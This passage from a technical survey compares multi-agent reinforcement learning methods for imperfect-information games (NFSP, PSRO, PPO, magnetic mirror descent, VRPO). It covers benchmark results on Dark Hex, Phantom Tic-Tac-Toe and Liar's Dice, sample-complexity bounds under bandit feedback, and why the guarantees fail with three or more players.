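Johannes Heinrich and David Silver's neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) gives each player a best-response network and an average-policy network. Before each game, a player chooses to play with the best-response network with a small probability, typically 0.1, and otherwise plays with the average-policy network. All the player's moves go into a buffer from which the best-response network learns by deep Q-learning. Moves that the best-response network chose also go into a second buffer, and the average-policy network learns to predict them.

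Since opponents mostly play their average policies, the first network learns an approximate reply to those policies. The second recovers the player's average policy, weighted by the player's own visits, as in D-AFP. The two networks learn at the same time, so NFSP never fully solves a best-response problem. Other learners can replace deep Q-learning to train the first network. For example, *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update.

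Deep versions of PSRO require a complete training run in every round, so whether they are practical depends on the number of rounds. In 2024, Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm proved exponential lower bounds on the number of rounds for double oracle, the method behind PSRO.

### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues compared these families directly in a large experiment, reported in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025). Magnetic mirror descent had looked better than NFSP and PPO in 2022, but Sokota and colleagues had tuned its main settings and run the others with defaults. Rudolph and colleagues noticed that PPO, like magnetic mirror descent, raises expected reward, adds a bonus for randomness and limits the size of each update. They proposed that well-tuned methods of this kind match or beat deep versions of fictitious play,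 double oracle and CFR.

Testing this required games large enough to need neural networks but small enough to solve for an exact best response. Rudolph and colleagues wrote fast code for computing exploitability in five such games.

| Game | Information states | States | First player's expected result at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 236 million | 0.018 |
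| Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 6.1 million | 19.1 billion | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 27.3 million | 29.3 billion | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 19.9 billion | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 27.1 billion | 0.550 |

In the dark and phantom games, players cannot see each other's moves. In the abrupt versions, a player who chooses an occupied cell loses the turn.

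The seven methods were NFSP, PSRO, R-NaD, ESCHER (a deep version of CFR), PPO, PPG (a PPO variant) and magnetic mirror descent. For each method and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings with three random seeds each, for 5,250 runs in total. They then reran the best five combinations with ten fresh seeds each, adding 1,750 runs, so that luck in tuning would not inflate the final scores. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and all methods used networks of the same size.

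PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent had the lowest exploitability and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO performed poorly in most games, and ESCHER performed poorly in all of them. Direct matches between the trained policies produced a similar ranking.

The best weights for the randomness bonus were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. Earlier PPO baselines may have failed because they were barely regularised. The best-performing methods approximate mirror descent on a regularised game with one network and a fixed reference, so the result does not support keeping a running total. R-NaD's moving reference removes the bias in theory, but it brought no advantage within 10 million steps.

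The experiment also tested fictitious play with exact tables instead of neural networks. After 512 rounds, its exploitability was 0.10 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, 0.19 in Abrupt Dark Hex and 0.29 in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. CFR reached 0.011, 0.030 and 0.016 in the same games. Averaging exact replies is slow too, so poorly learned replies cannot be the only reason for NFSP's weak results.

The exception is Dark Hex, where the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. Exact fictitious play found an equilibrium to within 0.0000002, and PSRO also found one on some seeds. As in the random mean-field games of Bench-MFG, methods that choose only the best action do well when a pure equilibrium exists.

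Rudolph and colleagues tested only one method from each best-response family and stress that other variants or longer training might do better. Their tuning may also have favoured the winning policy-gradient methods. They started NFSP from settings for Leduc poker, which has 936 information states, but took the randomness bonus for the policy-gradient methods from the 2022 work on magnetic mirror descent, which had used two of the same five games.

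NFSP and PSRO also started from a learning rate of 0.01 for Adam, the optimiser that all seven methods used. The sweep changed most settings by a factor of at most eight. If that limit applied to the learning rate, the lowest rate tested for NFSP and PSRO was no less than 0.00125, five times PPO's starting value. The sweep would then have missed the best rate if it was much smaller.

Rudolph and colleagues tried a wider range of training run lengths for PSRO. Longer runs made the results worse, with the exploitability reached by the best tenth of settings rising from 0.72–0.80 to 0.88–0.97, where 1 is the worst possible. With a fixed budget, training each reply for longer leaves fewer replies to mix.

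### Later comparisons

Later work has mostly improved the winning family of methods. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) identifies a source of noise that grows in games whose equilibrium strategies are random. PPO's estimate of an action's value depends partly on the moves that happen to follow it. In matching pennies, if the second player plays heads and tails with equal probability, heads is worth 0 to the first player, but each game returns +1 or −1. The paper's method, VRPO, averages over all possible next actions, as the recursion for policy evaluation does.

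VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of tuned versions of PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent on Liar's Dice and the two abrupt games, though VRPO used about 5% more computation. In two-player no-limit poker, it narrowly beat Slumbot, a program based on CFR, by 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands.

Holeček and Lisý found that the ranking of methods within the family depends on the game. Without their learned model of the game, R-NaD reached an approximate exploitability of 0.36 on 13-card Goofspiel, against 0.73 for magnetic mirror descent. On Battleship, R-NaD reached 1.16 and magnetic mirror descent 1.02, but this gap was smaller than the spread between runs. Training R-NaD inside the learned model lowered its Goofspiel figure to 0.17. These figures understate true exploitability because the opponents used to measure it were trained for a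 limited time. They are also sums of both players' possible gains, whereas Rudolph and colleagues report averages.

Plain policy-gradient self-play has also reached superhuman strength in a real-time strategy game, as *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

On the other side, *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) presents a PSRO variant that uses regret minimisation to choose the final mixture of best responses. In experiments with games such as Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel, it had the lowest exploitability after convergence. This supports combining best responses with a better mixing rule than earlier variants used. The result is weaker evidence about large games. A method can solve Leduc poker by learning precise probabilities in a few hundred situations that it visits repeatedly, whereas a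 policy in the five games of Rudolph and colleagues must act well in millions of situations it has rarely or never seen.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

With bandit feedback, a player sees only the payoff of the actions it took. Mirror descent has strong guarantees in this setting for two-player zero-sum games. Let X and Y be the numbers of information states of the two players, and A and B their numbers of actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, these are the numbers of games that guarantee average policies within ε of equilibrium:

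| Result | Games needed |
|---|---|
| Tadashi Kozuno and colleagues, 2021 | (X²A + Y²B)/ε² |
| Yu Bai and colleagues, 2022 | (XA + YB)/ε² |
| Côme Fiegel and colleagues, 2023, with the game's structure known | H · (A_X + B_Y)/ε² |
| Côme Fiegel and colleagues, 2023, with the structure unknown | H² · (A_X + B_Y)/ε² |

Here H is the length of the game, and A_X and B_Y are the two players' numbers of actions, each summed over that player's information states. Fiegel and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on their first bound by more than logarithmic factors.

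Even the optimal bounds require far more games than the neural experiments played. Abrupt Dark Hex has 27.3 million information states with up to nine actions each, so at ε = 0.1 the formula of Bai and colleagues gives up to about 25 billion games. Rudolph and colleagues trained for 10 million steps. Their networks had to generalise from the situations they saw to similar ones, and the theorems do not cover how well networks do this.

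Guarantees for the current policy are weaker. The usual way to estimate unseen payoffs is to divide each observed loss by the probability of the chosen action, but the variance of this estimate grows without bound as the probability approaches zero (*The Harder Path*, 2026). Early work reached a rate of only T^(−1/8) for the current policy, according to *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026).

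*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives the best possible error rates after t rounds. The average policy's error shrinks as t^(−1/2), and the current policy's as t^(−1/3) in expectation or t^(−1/4) with high probability, so halving the error takes 4, 8 or 16 times as many rounds, respectively. In *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026), a form of mirror descent attains t^(−1/4), and the method extends to games with several moves. If the players can also see each other's actions, the current policy can reach t^(−1/2) too.

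Best-response methods have weaker known guarantees than mirror descent. In the tabular setting, learning one reply against a fixed opponent takes on the order of XA/ε² games, about as many as mirror descent needs in total. Fictitious play learns a new reply every round, so if it needs about 1/ε² rounds, the total grows like 1/ε⁴ unless it can reuse old games. The number of rounds grows even faster in the games that Abernethy and colleagues constructed. NFSP avoids this repetition by never fully learning a reply, but it then no longer satisfies the assumption behind the convergence proof for fictitious play.

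### Three or more players

Most of these guarantees need two players with opposite interests. The regret bound of Hennes and colleagues holds for any number of players, but low regret leads to a Nash equilibrium only in the two-player zero-sum case. This result does not extend to three players whose payoffs add up to zero. Suppose Ann and Bo each choose a bar. Each earns 2 if both choose bar 1, 1 if both choose bar 2, and nothing otherwise. Cy makes no choice and pays their winnings, so the payoffs add up to zero even though Ann and Bo have the same interests.

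Suppose Ann and Bo go to bar 1 together in half of the rounds and to bar 2 together in the other half. Each earns 1.5 on average, and always going to bar 1 would have earned 1, so neither has any regret. Under their average policies, however, each independently chooses either bar with probability ½. Each then earns 0.75 on average and could earn 1 by always choosing bar 1.

The proof for two-player zero-sum games fails here because it needs the players' payoffs to add up to zero, both in the record of play and under the average policies, so that only the regrets remain. Ann and Bo's payoffs don't cancel, since they add up to 3 in the record and to 1.5 under the averages. The record of play still approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, and Bai and colleagues extended their sample bounds to that weaker goal in games with several players.

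The main theorem supporting regularisation, by Sokota and colleagues, also doesn't cover a game like Ann and Bo's, because it depends on zero-sum games being monotone and theirs is not. A strong enough penalty can still produce a single stable solution, but reducing the penalty may bring back several equilibria or cycles.

Best-response methods can also fail to converge. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever in a two-player game whose payoffs do not add up to zero, and that even the average policies do not converge. Best responses can still be used to measure exploitability with any number of players.

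A Nash equilibrium also gives a player a weaker guarantee in these games. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium policy guarantees a player at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Here, if Ann follows the equilibrium at bar 1 while Bo follows the one at bar 2, both earn nothing.

Policy-gradient self-play can still produce strong players in such games. In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, VRPO beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by 0.152 points per game. The methods behind Ataraxos also beat PerfectDou and set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Both dou dizhu results come from matches against other programs, which can miss weaknesses that a best response would find. Fan and Farina write that no general convergence theorem covers VRPO with neural networks.
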